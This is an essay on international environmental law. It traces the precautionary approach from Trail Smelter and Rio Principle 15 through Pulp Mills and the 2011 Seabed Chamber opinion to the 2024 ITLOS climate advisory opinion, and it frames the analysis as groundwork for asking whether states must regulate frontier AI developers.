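# Precaution in the 2024 and 2025 climate advisory opinions, and whether it obliges states to restrain AI developers

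## Prevention, due diligence and precaution in international law before 2024

In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), and in July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), advised on what states must do about climate change. Both concluded that states must regulate private emitters of greenhouse gases with due diligence, and that this includes precaution. Neither court had to settle a scientific controversy. The ICJ called the risk to the climate system "indisputably established" (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). But precaution is meant for cases where the science is incomplete, so the opinions leave it unclear how much precaution requires when experts disagree. Artificial intelligence is a current example, because some researchers believe that the most capable general-purpose systems could cause a catastrophe,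 but there is no consensus on how likely that is. Three law professors in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate the technology despite this uncertainty. Whether the climate opinions support a duty to restrain frontier AI developers, the companies that train those systems, depends first on the law as it stood before the two opinions.

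### What an advisory opinion is

An advisory opinion is a court's non-binding answer to a legal question from a body authorized to ask it. The proceedings have no claimant or defendant. The UN General Assembly put the climate question to the ICJ in a resolution of 29 March 2023, under Article 96 of the UN Charter. The Court addressed only existing obligations, since it regards making new law as the task of legislators. It also declined to decide whether any particular state had broken those obligations, because that would require assessing the facts of each case separately.

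Advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry legal weight. If a court has read the law correctly, the rule it describes already binds states, and a government that wants to depart from that rule has to explain where the court went wrong. Courts also cite advisory opinions much as they cite judgments. In 2025 the ICJ relied on its own 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons to show that environmental duties extend to areas beyond any state's control, and on the 2024 ITLOS opinion to show that the standard of care is strict. The decision that did most to advance precaution before 2024 was also an advisory opinion, whereas the Trail Smelter award, the Southern Bluefin Tuna order and the Pulp Mills judgment, all discussed below, bound the states that were parties to them.

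### Three related ideas

Prevention is the oldest and best established of these ideas. It is part of customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. A state must use all means at its disposal to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the environment. The ICJ derived this duty from a more general no-harm principle, which it had applied in the 1949 Corfu Channel case. In its usual form, prevention concerns risks that people already understand, such as a factory discharging a known poison into a shared river.

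Precaution concerns risks that people do not yet understand well. The precautionary approach is the rule that lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. Many lawyers call it the "precautionary principle", but some governments have resisted the word "principle" because it sounds more like binding law.

Due diligence is the standard of care by which a court judges a state's efforts to prevent harm. It varies with the risk, what the state knows and what it can do. In a 2007 judgment on the prevention of genocide, which it later quoted in its climate opinion, the ICJ explained that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it but is not obliged to succeed. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to one of result.

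Suppose a landlord lets the ground floor of a block of flats to a dry cleaner. The usual solvent is known to be harmful to breathe, so the landlord insists on proper ventilation, which is prevention. The cleaner then switches to a new solvent, which two small studies have linked to liver damage and a third has not. Under a precautionary approach, the landlord asks for better extraction without waiting for a fourth study, at least if the equipment is affordable. Due diligence is the standard for judging the landlord's conduct in both situations. It depends on whether the lease contained rules, and whether anyone inspected the premises and acted on complaints. If fumes reach a bedroom despite all this, the landlord has not necessarily failed to exercise due diligence.

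### Trail Smelter and the proof of injury

Accounts of the modern law of prevention usually start with an arbitration between the United States and Canada. A private company, Consolidated Mining and Smelting, operated a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about ten miles north of the border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. In 1931 a joint commission assessed the damage at $350,000 and Canada agreed to pay, but the pollution continued. Under a convention concluded at Ottawa in April 1935, the two governments submitted the dispute to an American, a Canadian and a Belgian arbitrator. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains their awards of 1938 and 1941.

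The 1938 award dealt with past damage. According to the summary on InforMEA, an online portal for environmental treaties and case law, the tribunal found that harm had occurred between 1932 and 1937 and ordered an indemnity of $78,000. In 1941 the tribunal turned to future harm and formulated the case's famous rule that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in the territory of another. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" established the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct and said the Canadian government had a duty to make that conduct comply.

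This award already contains much of the later law, including the idea that a government answers for what it allows a private company to do, but it does not address uncertainty about harm. The United States could satisfy the evidentiary condition because the effects of sulphur dioxide were visible and the tribunal had several years of damage to examine. For the same reason, the arbitrators felt able to set a regime for the smelter's future operation, even though they found that no damage had occurred since the first award. A state that feared a new industrial process but could not point to an injury would have had little to bring before them.

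### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

States addressed that gap in general terms half a century later, when the UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro adopted the United Nations' *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) on 14 June 1992. Some had hoped for an "Earth Charter" of legal rights and obligations. An introductory note on the declaration and its 1972 predecessor, the *Stockholm Declaration* (2014), describes the Rio text as a compromise. The declaration does not bind states, but according to the commentary in GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, Principle 15 was the first global codification of the precautionary approach, whose central element is anticipating harm.

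Under the first of Principle 15's two sentences, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Under the second, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. Most later disagreements about precaution concern one of these phrases.

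The precautionary rule applies only if there is a threat. The drafters did not specify how much evidence is needed to establish one, and this is probably the largest gap in the text. Conjecture cannot be enough, because almost any activity would then qualify, but requiring clear and convincing evidence would return the law to the standard of the 1941 Trail Smelter award.

The threatened damage must also be serious or irreversible, and either is enough. Serious harm falls within the rule even if it could be repaired, naturally or with money, and on a literal reading irreversible harm need not be large.

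Principle 15 is worded negatively on uncertainty, and it achieves less than many of its supporters suppose. A government can no longer justify inaction merely by pointing to a lack of full scientific certainty, but it may still decline to act because a measure would be ineffective or because its cost is out of proportion to the benefit. The principle does not specify who must prove what in court. It also does not distinguish between degrees of doubt, although full certainty is lacking both for a hypothesis that nearly all specialists accept and for one that most of them reject.

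The reference to cost-effective measures limits what the principle demands, since it implies weighing a measure's cost against its likely benefit. A state that does not know the probability of the harm will find that benefit hard to calculate, and the drafters offered no method. The reference to capabilities allows more to be asked of states with greater scientific and technical means. Both sentences of Principle 15 are confined to the environment, so applying it to other dangers requires a further argument.

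Treaties soon made the idea binding in particular fields. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, also from 1992, has a precautionary clause in Article 3. A 1995 agreement on fish stocks that straddle or migrate across maritime boundaries went further than Rio. Under its Article 6, states may not cite a lack of adequate scientific information as a reason to delay conservation measures or not take them. That rule has no threshold of serious damage and no condition about cost. The agreement was not yet in force when a dispute over one of those migratory species reached a court.

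### Southern Bluefin Tuna

Australia, Japan and New Zealand manage the southern bluefin tuna jointly through a commission and had agreed a national catch for each country. In 1998 Japan ran a pilot programme of experimental fishing and planned three annual programmes to follow. Its partners complained that this took fish beyond the agreed allocations. Japan replied that the programme posed no further threat to the stock, that it was needed to estimate more reliably whether the species could recover, and that the dispute was scientific, not legal. Australia and New Zealand took the matter to arbitration. Since the arbitral tribunal did not yet exist, they asked ITLOS for provisional measures, which are temporary orders that preserve a situation until a final decision. Among other things, they asked it to order all three states to act consistently with the precautionary principle.

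When ITLOS issued its order in *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), the parties agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history, but disagreed about whether existing conservation measures had begun to improve it. The judges admitted that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. Under the Trail Smelter standard, that admission would have defeated the claim. The Tribunal still found that the parties should act "with prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock, and that measures were urgent. By 18 votes to 4, it held the three countries to their last agreed annual catches (5,265 tonnes for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand) unless they agreed otherwise. By 20 votes to 2, it barred experimental fishing unless the other parties consented or the catch counted against the national allocation.

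The judges avoided the word "precautionary" in these findings and did not order the parties to follow the precautionary principle. Tullio Treves, one of the majority, regretted this reticence on the question of urgency. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, Treves (1999) explained that a collapse of the stock in the few months before the arbitrators could act was uncertain and unlikely. The urgency lay in stopping a trend towards collapse, and because it was doubtful whether that trend was continuing, only a precautionary assessment could justify the order. He did not think this required a view on customary law, because he considered caution inherent in provisional measures. He noted that the Italian, Portuguese and Spanish terms for such measures contain the word.

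Schiffman's (2005) description of the case as a rare judicial pronouncement on precaution in marine conservation is fair, but the case has limited reach. The order was meant to be temporary, and the arbitral tribunal revoked it in August 2000 after finding that it lacked jurisdiction. All three governments also agreed that the fish stock was severely depleted. They disagreed only about whether it was recovering and how much difference the extra fishing would make. The case therefore offers little guidance for a dispute in which one side denies that there is any danger.

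### Pulp Mills and the burden of proof

A fuller test came before the ICJ in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over the river that forms their border. In 2005, Uruguay authorised one of the largest pulp mills in the world over strenuous Argentine objections, and the mill began operating in November 2007 (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). A 1975 bilateral treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, governed the use of the river. Argentina argued that the Statute contained a precautionary approach that reversed the burden of proof, so Uruguay had to show that the mill was safe. It also argued that the Statute in any event placed the burden equally on both parties. Uruguay answered that only an explicit treaty provision could reverse the burden.

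In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the ICJ sided with Uruguay on both points. It applied the established rule that the party asserting a fact must prove it, but added that the respondent should still co-operate by producing evidence in its possession. It addressed precaution in a single sentence of paragraph 164, where it said that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" in interpreting and applying the Statute, but that it does not follow that the approach reverses the burden of proof. The Court did not indicate the source of that relevance or what difference it would make.

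In practice, inconclusive evidence counted against Argentina, the state alleging harm. Argentina relied, among other evidence, on a fish with elevated levels of dioxins and furans. Uruguay responded that many other industries operate along the river and that the species migrates widely. The Court found no clear evidence linking an increase in these substances to the mill, and it reached similar conclusions on malformed plankton and air pollution. The ICJ's press release of the same day, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), reports that the Court found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to co-operate during the planning of the mills and, by eleven to three, that it had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the environment.

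According to the European Society of International Law's reflection *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, failure to carry out procedural duties, such as assessing environmental impacts and notifying neighbours, can amount to a lack of due diligence and so violate the substantive duty to prevent harm. The same procedural duties also exist independently in customary law. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ confirmed that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse effect across a border. This requirement is partly precautionary, since the assessment takes place before anyone knows what the effects will be, but it leaves open what the state must do if the results are ambiguous.

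Specialists had mixed reactions to the judgment. Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, welcomed its clarifications on due diligence and impact assessment but were more critical of it overall. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, the ICJ judge observed that both parties had invoked general principles of environmental law, yet the Court "preferred not to dwell upon them", for reasons that escaped him. He counted prevention and precaution among those principles and thought the Court had missed a unique occasion to address them.

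### The Seabed Disputes Chamber's opinion of 2011

Less than a year later, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS took the step that the ICJ had avoided. The Chamber deals with mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, which the law of the sea convention calls "the Area". A company may mine there only with the sponsorship of a state and under the supervision of the International Seabed Authority. The Chamber had to advise on the obligations of a sponsoring state. According to ITLOS's press release, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), the opinion was the Chamber's first decision and the first advisory opinion requested of it.

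The convention makes sponsoring states responsible for ensuring that their contractors comply with the rules. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber read "ensure" as an obligation of due diligence, noting that the French *veiller à* and Spanish *velar* express diligence more clearly than the English. A state must do its utmost to obtain compliance but is not liable for every violation by the company. The Chamber called due diligence "a variable concept" because measures that were once sufficient may no longer be enough in light of new scientific or technological knowledge, and because the standard must be stricter for riskier activities. On this point it cited the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which also require best efforts rather than a guarantee.

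Paragraphs 125 to 135 concern precaution. The argument in them starts on firm ground and becomes bolder as it proceeds.

The Authority had issued two sets of regulations on prospecting and exploration, one for metallic nodules and one for sulphide deposits. Both required sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach as Principle 15 describes it (paragraph 125). The Chamber quoted Principle 15 and held that the regulations had turned a non-binding statement into a binding obligation (126 and 127). It noted that the principle's second sentence covers only serious or irreversible damage and cost-effective measures, and that the mention of capabilities permits differences between states (128 and 129). It later explained that these differences depend on the scientific knowledge and technical capability a state has in the relevant field, and that the label "developed" or "developing" is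 only a rough guide to them. The Chamber noted that the regulations covered only certain activities, but it expected the Authority to repeat or develop the approach when it regulated extraction and other minerals (130).

Up to this point, precaution bound sponsoring states because particular regulations contained it. In paragraph 131, the Chamber held that precaution is also "an integral part" of the general duty of due diligence owed by any state that sponsors a contractor, whether or not the regulations cover the activity. That duty requires the state to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage from its contractors' activities, including where scientific evidence on the scope and possible negative impact of an activity is insufficient but "there are plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregarded those risks would fail to meet its duty of due diligence.

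"Plausible indications" partly fills the gap that the Rio Declaration left. The phrase names the level of evidence at which a threat begins to count, somewhere above conjecture and well below the clear and convincing evidence of Trail Smelter. The Chamber did not define it further. It set no probability and did not explain whose judgement of plausibility should prevail if specialists differ. Little was known about how seabed mining would affect the deep ocean, but the potential harm was of a familiar type, because the machinery disturbs the seabed and discharges waste into the water. The question there would normally be how much damage to expect and where. The Chamber had no occasion to consider a danger whose existence is itself in dispute.

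The Chamber also attached only a modest consequence to plausible indications of risk. A state breaches the duty by disregarding the risk. A state that investigates it, imposes some safeguards and allows the work to continue has not disregarded it, and paragraph 131 does not require a ban or a moratorium. When the Chamber stated this general duty, it did not repeat the Rio condition that the damage be serious or irreversible. The omission could be read as extending the rule to lesser damage, but it seems more natural to read it as brevity, since the Chamber had recited the condition only three paragraphs before.

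The Chamber supported this step with the tuna order of 1999, whose words about prudence and caution it read as implicitly linking due diligence and precaution (132). The standard contract for sulphide exploration required the contractor itself to apply a precautionary approach, so the sponsoring state had to ensure that it did (133). The equivalent contract for nodules had no such clause, but the general obligation in paragraph 131 still required the state to take measures in its own legal system to oblige the companies it sponsored to adopt the approach (134).

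The remark that other lawyers quoted most is in paragraph 135. The Chamber observed that a growing number of treaties and other instruments had incorporated the precautionary approach, many of them in the Rio wording, and said this had "initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". That stopped short of finding that the approach was already custom. A note by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) called the remark perhaps the most significant point in the passage. The reasoning is thin. The Chamber did not apply the ordinary test for custom, which examines how states behave outside treaties and whether they regard themselves as legally bound to behave that way. As further evidence it cited the ICJ's sentence in Pulp Mills. It suggested reading that sentence in the light of the rule that treaty interpreters should consider other relevant rules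 of international law between the parties, which would imply that precaution was already such a rule. The ICJ had not said this, and had used the same sentence to deny Argentina the benefit it wanted from precaution.

Later enthusiasts for the opinion tend to overlook another limit. The general obligation in paragraph 131 applies to sponsoring states, which have chosen to vouch for a particular company in an area that belongs to no one. The Chamber did not state that precaution forms part of due diligence wherever a state has a duty to prevent harm, although that was a plausible inference in 2011.

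### Rule, principle or guide: the dispute in 2023

By the time the climate requests reached the courts, there were three views of precaution's legal status. If precaution is a customary rule, any state that ignores it commits a wrongful act, even if no treaty mentions it. If it is a general principle of law, which Article 38 of the ICJ's Statute lists as a separate source, a court may draw on it where treaties and custom provide no rule. If it is only a guide, it influences how courts read other obligations but has no legal force of its own.

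Governments had argued over the legal status of precaution before the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization in 1998, in a dispute about a European ban on hormone-treated beef. The European Communities maintained that precaution had become a customary rule, or at least a general principle. The United States denied that it was custom and preferred to call it an approach. Canada accepted only that it was an emerging principle of law. The Appellate Body declined to take a position. The following year, Treves noted that other courts and tribunals had recently avoided the question, and he sympathised with his own Tribunal's reluctance to answer it.

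Scholars were also divided. In their treatise on international environmental law, Philippe Sands and co-authors found enough support among states for a strong argument that precaution reflects custom. Among judges, Cançado Trindade argued most clearly that it was a general principle, and he expressly tied this argument to Article 38. Druzin and colleagues later classified it the same way in their argument about AI, but acknowledged that its exact legal contours remain debated, citing work by Daniel Bodansky, by Alan Boyle and Catherine Redgwell, and by Frédéric Sourgens. The ICJ's position in 2010 was closest to the third view, since it accepted only that precaution might have a role in interpretation. The Seabed Disputes Chamber took a position between the first and third views. It identified a trend towards custom and treated precaution as a binding part of due diligence.

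That last position made the dispute less important than it appears. By 2023, nobody seriously doubted that states have a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, or that due diligence is the standard for judging whether they have met it. If diligence already includes attention to plausible indications of risk, a state must exercise precaution whether or not precaution is a free-standing rule. But this solution rested on one advisory opinion about seabed mining, which the ICJ had yet to endorse. In its March 2023 question, the General Assembly asked the Court to have particular regard to the duty of due diligence and the principle of prevention of significant harm, but did not list precaution.

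## May 2024: the law of the sea tribunal applies precaution to greenhouse gases

The law of the sea tribunal answered a narrower question while the ICJ was still considering the one from the General Assembly. On 31 October 2021, two island countries, Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda, signed an agreement that set up a new body, the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law, and authorised it to ask the Tribunal for advisory opinions. The Commission had six member states when it filed its request on 12 December 2022. ITLOS's *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Commission of Small Island* (2024), issued on 21 May 2024, was the first advisory opinion on climate change from any international court.

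The Commission asked what specific obligations the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have in relation to climate change. Part (a) concerned the duty to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution, and part (b) the broader duty to protect and preserve the marine environment. The judges answered both parts unanimously and five of them added declarations, according to ITLOS's press release of the same day, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024). One of the five argued in *Declaration of Judge Kittichaisaree* that an advisory opinion has no less authority than a judgment, because the judges reach it with the same rigour.

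### Why the Tribunal applied only the Convention

Under its Statute, the Tribunal has jurisdiction over matters that another international agreement specifically refers to it. *Three Goals of States as They Seek Advisory Opinions from ITLOS* explains that as few as two states can conclude such an agreement. A request from the General Assembly to the ICJ needs much wider support. Some participants objected that states outside the Commission had not consented to the request. The Tribunal answered that their consent was irrelevant because an advisory opinion is not binding.

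The founding agreement also limited the Commission to legal questions within the scope of the Convention. Several participants nevertheless invited the judges to identify states' obligations under international law generally, or under the climate treaties. The Tribunal declined (paragraphs 140 to 142). It would take other rules into account only to interpret the Convention. It also left aside the consequences of a breach, because the Commission had asked about obligations and not mentioned responsibility or liability.

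All of the Tribunal's reasoning about precaution interprets one treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Convention had 169 parties at the time, 168 states and the European Union. The United States was not a party. Applying the reasoning to a non-party, or to a danger that does not affect the marine environment, requires arguing by analogy or finding the same rule in customary law.

### Emissions as marine pollution

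The Commission phrased its request as if the Convention's pollution rules cover greenhouse gases. The judges examined whether they do, because the 1982 text mentions neither climate change nor greenhouse gases. Article 1 defines marine pollution as substances or energy that humans directly or indirectly introduce into the marine environment, if this "results or is likely to result" in deleterious effects such as harm to marine life or hazards to human health. ITLOS divided the definition into three criteria and required emissions to satisfy all of them (161).

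First, there must be a substance or energy. A gas is a substance, and heat is a form of energy (163 and 164). Second, humans must introduce it into the sea. They introduce carbon dioxide directly, because it dissolves in seawater, and heat indirectly, because greenhouse gases trap it in the atmosphere and the ocean then stores it (172). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988 to assess the science, estimates that the ocean has absorbed about a quarter of the carbon dioxide from human activities and more than 90% of the excess heat. Third, this must cause, or be likely to cause, deleterious effects. The judges relied on ocean warming, rising sea levels and acidification, all of which the IPCC had documented and states had widely acknowledged (175 to 178). Surface water, for example, has become 26% more acidic since the industrial era began.

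The Tribunal concluded that greenhouse gas emissions are marine pollution (179). Some participants had objected that this would amount to legislation. The objection is not very strong, because the Convention's drafters listed no pollutants and chose a general definition that covers anything that meets it. In his lecture *The Advisory Opinion of ITLOS on Climate Change*, the Tribunal's president, Heidar (2025), attributed the Convention's "future-proof" quality partly to such open-ended language.

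The IPCC had already observed damage, so the judges could reach this conclusion without the words "likely to result". They still noted that the definition includes potential effects and sets neither a degree of likelihood nor a minimum level of harm (174). This became important when they looked for a basis for precaution.

### Necessary measures and the role of science

Once emissions count as pollution, article 194 applies to them. Under its first paragraph, states must take all measures necessary to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from any source, using the best practicable means at their disposal and in accordance with their capabilities. ITLOS read "necessary" broadly, to include measures that help achieve this aim as well as indispensable ones (203). States do not have to end emissions immediately (199). Each state chooses its own measures, but its opinion that they are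 sufficient is not decisive, because necessity is judged objectively (206). The relevant factors include the science, international rules on climate change, and the state's means and capabilities (207).

The Tribunal found that the best available science on climate change is in the reports of the IPCC (208). It described in unusual detail how the organisation works. The IPCC has 195 member countries, whose representatives approve each summary for policymakers line by line and accept the underlying report as a whole. The scientists attach a level of confidence or a probability to their findings, so that "very likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 90%. Most participants called the reports authoritative and none challenged them (51). Heidar later described science as a "leitmotif" of the opinion. Few courts have an expert assessment that the governments appearing before them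 have already endorsed.

Participants disagreed about the legal effect of the science. Some argued that states must take every measure objectively necessary to keep warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Others replied that this would turn scientific information into a legal obligation and ignore the other factors governments must consider (211). The Tribunal held that science is crucial but does not determine the necessary measures by itself (212). It regarded the temperature goal and emissions timeline in the 2015 Paris Agreement as particularly relevant (215), but did not consider compliance with that agreement sufficient (223).

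In paragraph 213, ITLOS stated that determining necessary measures does not require scientific certainty, and that without it states "must apply the precautionary approach" to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The Convention does not mention precaution, but the judges considered it implicit in the notion of pollution, which includes potential harmful effects. They quoted the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 remark about a trend towards making the approach part of customary law, but did not say that it had since become so. They wrote that precaution was all the more necessary here because the best available science showed that emissions may cause serious and irreversible damage.

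The argument from the definition of pollution is weaker than it looks, because the definition uses the word "likely", which in ordinary usage excludes remote possibilities. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, though the Tribunal did not adopt that scale for the Convention. The definition shows that states must act before damage occurs, but simple prevention also requires that. It does not obviously show that they must act on thin evidence. Other articles that use "may cause" instead of "likely to result" support precaution better, and the judges relied on one of them later in the opinion.

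### Stringent due diligence

Article 194 imposes an obligation of conduct, so the Tribunal held states to a standard of due diligence, including in how they regulate private emitters (paragraphs 233 to 236). The 2011 Chamber had made that standard stricter for riskier activities, and in paragraph 239 the Tribunal explained that risk covers both the probability or foreseeability of harm and its severity or magnitude. It also listed scientific and technological information, relevant international rules and urgency as factors that affect the standard.

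The judges did not explain how to combine probability with severity. An activity that often causes minor damage could have the same expected harm as one that might, very rarely, cause a disaster, yet a government would probably regulate them very differently. The opinion contains no guidance on which calls for greater diligence.

Greenhouse gases did not raise this difficulty, because the risk was high on both counts. In paragraph 241, the Tribunal cited the IPCC's finding, made with very high confidence, that risks and damage escalate with every increment of warming. It also noted broad agreement among scientists that exceeding 1.5°C would have severe consequences for the sea. It therefore held that the standard of due diligence must be "stringent". In paragraph 243, it restated the reason as the high risk of serious and irreversible harm.

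The standard can be even stricter where pollution affects other states (256). Under article 192, the general duty to protect the marine environment, states must take measures "as far-reaching and efficacious as possible" (399). The measures required of a state depend on its capabilities and resources. Wealthier states must do more, but even a poor state must do whatever it can (241).

### Precaution when the evidence is insufficient

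In paragraph 242, ITLOS started from the Chamber's view that precaution is part of due diligence. It concluded that a state fails in this duty if it disregards, or does not adequately account for, the risks of activities under its jurisdiction or control, even if there is insufficient scientific evidence about the probability and severity of the harm.

Paragraphs 241 and 242 both concern due diligence and count against a lax government, but in different ways. Under paragraph 241, scientific consensus that harm is foreseeable and severe raises the standard of care. Paragraph 242 adds that precaution prevents a government from using gaps in the science as an excuse for neglect. The Tribunal did not hold that uncertainty itself makes the standard stringent.

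Suppose a coastal state licenses two factories. One discharges a metal that every major assessment has linked to the death of coral. The other makes a new coating for ships' hulls, which four small studies have examined with conflicting results. The state must set strict limits on the metal, inspect the factory regularly and impose penalties large enough to matter to the owner. For the coating, the state breaches its duty if no official has read the studies, or if officials have read them and done nothing. It might comply by ordering further tests and restricting discharges in the meantime.

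It is less clear whether the state must treat the coating as strictly as the metal. Paragraph 239 makes severity part of risk, so one could argue that a severe enough outcome calls for stringent diligence even if nobody can estimate its probability. But the Tribunal adopted the stringent standard only after finding, with support from IPCC evidence, that the risk was high in both foreseeability and severity. A government facing disputed warnings about artificial intelligence would have the same problem. It would more naturally start from paragraph 242, which is the less demanding of the two paragraphs.

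Paragraph 242 also omits the Chamber's 2011 requirement of "plausible indications" of risk. This evidentiary threshold probably still applies, since the Tribunal cited the paragraph in which the Chamber had set it. Read literally, though, the new wording would require a state to account for any risk that someone could imagine. The Tribunal also made the duty more demanding, since a state can now breach it by giving a risk inadequate attention as well as by disregarding it. The duty now applies to every party to the Convention, not only to states that sponsor seabed mining, at least for marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

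However, precaution had little effect on the main result. The operative replies, reproduced in the ITLOS press release, mention it only in connection with conserving fish and other living resources and with the spread of non-indigenous species, not with the duty to control emissions. If the judges had omitted paragraph 242, the stringent standard would still stand, because it rests on the scientific findings in paragraph 241. Later courts may rely on reasoning outside the operative part, but a lawyer who cites the opinion for precaution should admit that the Tribunal did not need it to decide how strictly states must regulate emissions.

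Uncertainty mattered more in the parts of the opinion on marine life. ITLOS observed that many uncertainties remain about how climate change will affect particular regions, and held that article 192 requires states to anticipate risk, depending on the circumstances (427). It took a similar view of species that move into new waters as the sea warms. Article 196 covers introductions that "may cause significant and harmful changes", and the judges read "may" as implying the precautionary approach (434). They adopted the International Law Commission's explanation that "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, which is a lower threshold than the Rio Declaration's "serious or irreversible damage". Still, nobody before the Tribunal denied that the ocean was warming, and the uncertainty was about where this well-understood process would cause harm and how much.

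### Assessing planned activities

A government cannot account for a risk it has not investigated. Article 206 therefore requires an environmental impact assessment when a state has reasonable grounds for believing that a planned activity under its jurisdiction or control may cause substantial pollution of the marine environment, or significant and harmful changes to it. ITLOS confirmed that the duty covers public and private projects, on land and at sea (358 and 360), and that customary law also requires such assessments (355).

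The words "reasonable grounds" leave the state some discretion. The Tribunal limited that discretion by holding that the possibility of harm is an objective question of fact and scientific knowledge, and that potential harm is enough. It added that the precautionary approach "may restrict the margin of discretion" (361). This is a more practical use of precaution than the general statement in paragraph 242, because a state can no longer justify not ordering a study on the ground that the danger is unproven. The Tribunal did not say how strong the grounds for suspicion must be.

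Climate change is difficult to assess project by project, because hardly any single project has a noticeable effect on ocean temperature. A hundred developers could each truthfully report that their new power station makes no measurable difference. In paragraph 365 the Tribunal recognised that activities may be insignificant in isolation but significant together. It said cautiously that article 206 "does not preclude" an assessment of cumulative or socio-economic effects. Two paragraphs later it concluded more firmly that any planned activity that may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes through greenhouse gas emissions, "including cumulative effects", must undergo an assessment.

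The opinion sets no minimum volume of emissions below which a project is exempt. Read literally, the cumulative test could cover almost anything that burns fuel, so governments will have to set a threshold themselves. They also decide what an assessment contains, as the ICJ held in Pulp Mills. One participant argued that the methods for assessing a project's emissions and their effects on the sea needed further study (353), and the Tribunal did not supply any such methods.

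After approving an activity, states must monitor its effects and publish the results (349 to 351). Articles 200 and 201 also require states to cooperate in research, exchange data and develop scientific criteria for regulation. A state that has joined a climate treaty must still cooperate, because governments have to keep developing the rules as knowledge improves (311). These provisions make it hard for a state to rely on ignorance that it could have reduced, but they do not settle what it must do if experts still disagree after a proper assessment.

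### New technologies and marine geoengineering

The Tribunal came closest to a dispute about an uncertain technology when some participants raised marine geoengineering, which is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the ocean to counter climate change. One example is adding iron to the water so that plankton absorb more carbon. Such a project might slow warming, but it might also damage the ecosystem where it takes place.

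ITLOS addressed marine geoengineering in one paragraph (231). Under article 195, states may not respond to pollution by moving the damage elsewhere or by turning one type of pollution into another. Marine geoengineering would be contrary to that article if it had the second effect. It might also fall under article 196, which requires states to take all necessary measures against marine pollution from the use of technologies under their jurisdiction or control. The judges also noted that other treaty bodies had already discussed and regulated the practice.

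These remarks mean that a new technology is not exempt from the Convention merely because it is meant to protect the environment. They are not a ban, since the finding on article 195 is conditional and the judges did not say whether any existing technique meets the condition. The judges also did not apply the precautionary approach, which would have been difficult because precaution can support both sides. Opponents can say that nobody knows what large quantities of iron would do to the sea, and supporters can answer that the damage from unchecked warming is serious and irreversible. A rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction gives a government no basis for choosing which of these dangers to accept.

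The reference to technologies in article 196 is also limited to marine pollution that results from using them. It does not cover a technology that harms people without introducing a substance or energy into the sea.

### How much the opinion leaves open

Campaigners welcomed the finding that states must regulate emissions but wanted more definite obligations. Oxfam America's *International Tribunal for Law of the Sea Recognizes States Must Prevent Greenhouse* criticises the opinion for leaving states to determine which measures are necessary, even though the Tribunal repeatedly emphasised precaution. Much supports this criticism. The judges never defined "stringent", rejected the argument that keeping warming to 1.5°C is a legal minimum, and offered no method for dividing the necessary reductions between countries. A government therefore cannot tell from the opinion whether a planned cut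 of 30%, for example, is enough.

The Tribunal had anticipated part of this criticism. In paragraph 257, it warned against treating due diligence as an obligation that depends largely on a state's discretion or necessarily demands less effort. The obligation's content is objective, and it can be "highly demanding". This answers the criticism that states may do as they please, but the Tribunal still did not specify how much effort is enough.

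Kittichaisaree gave a fuller defence. His declaration does not discuss precaution, but it deals with how much a stringent duty of conduct can require. He would have preferred not to divide obligations strictly into those of conduct and those of result, because many belong partly to both. He considered "all necessary measures" a substantially higher threshold than best efforts, and he cited dictionary definitions of "efficacious", a word used in paragraph 399, as able to produce the intended result. He saw little practical difference between the two kinds of obligation in the context of climate change, and so accepted the Tribunal's classification. His view probably goes further than the text he was defending, because the Tribunal expressly held in paragraph 238 that article 194 does not require states to achieve the control of pollution, only to take the measures necessary for it.

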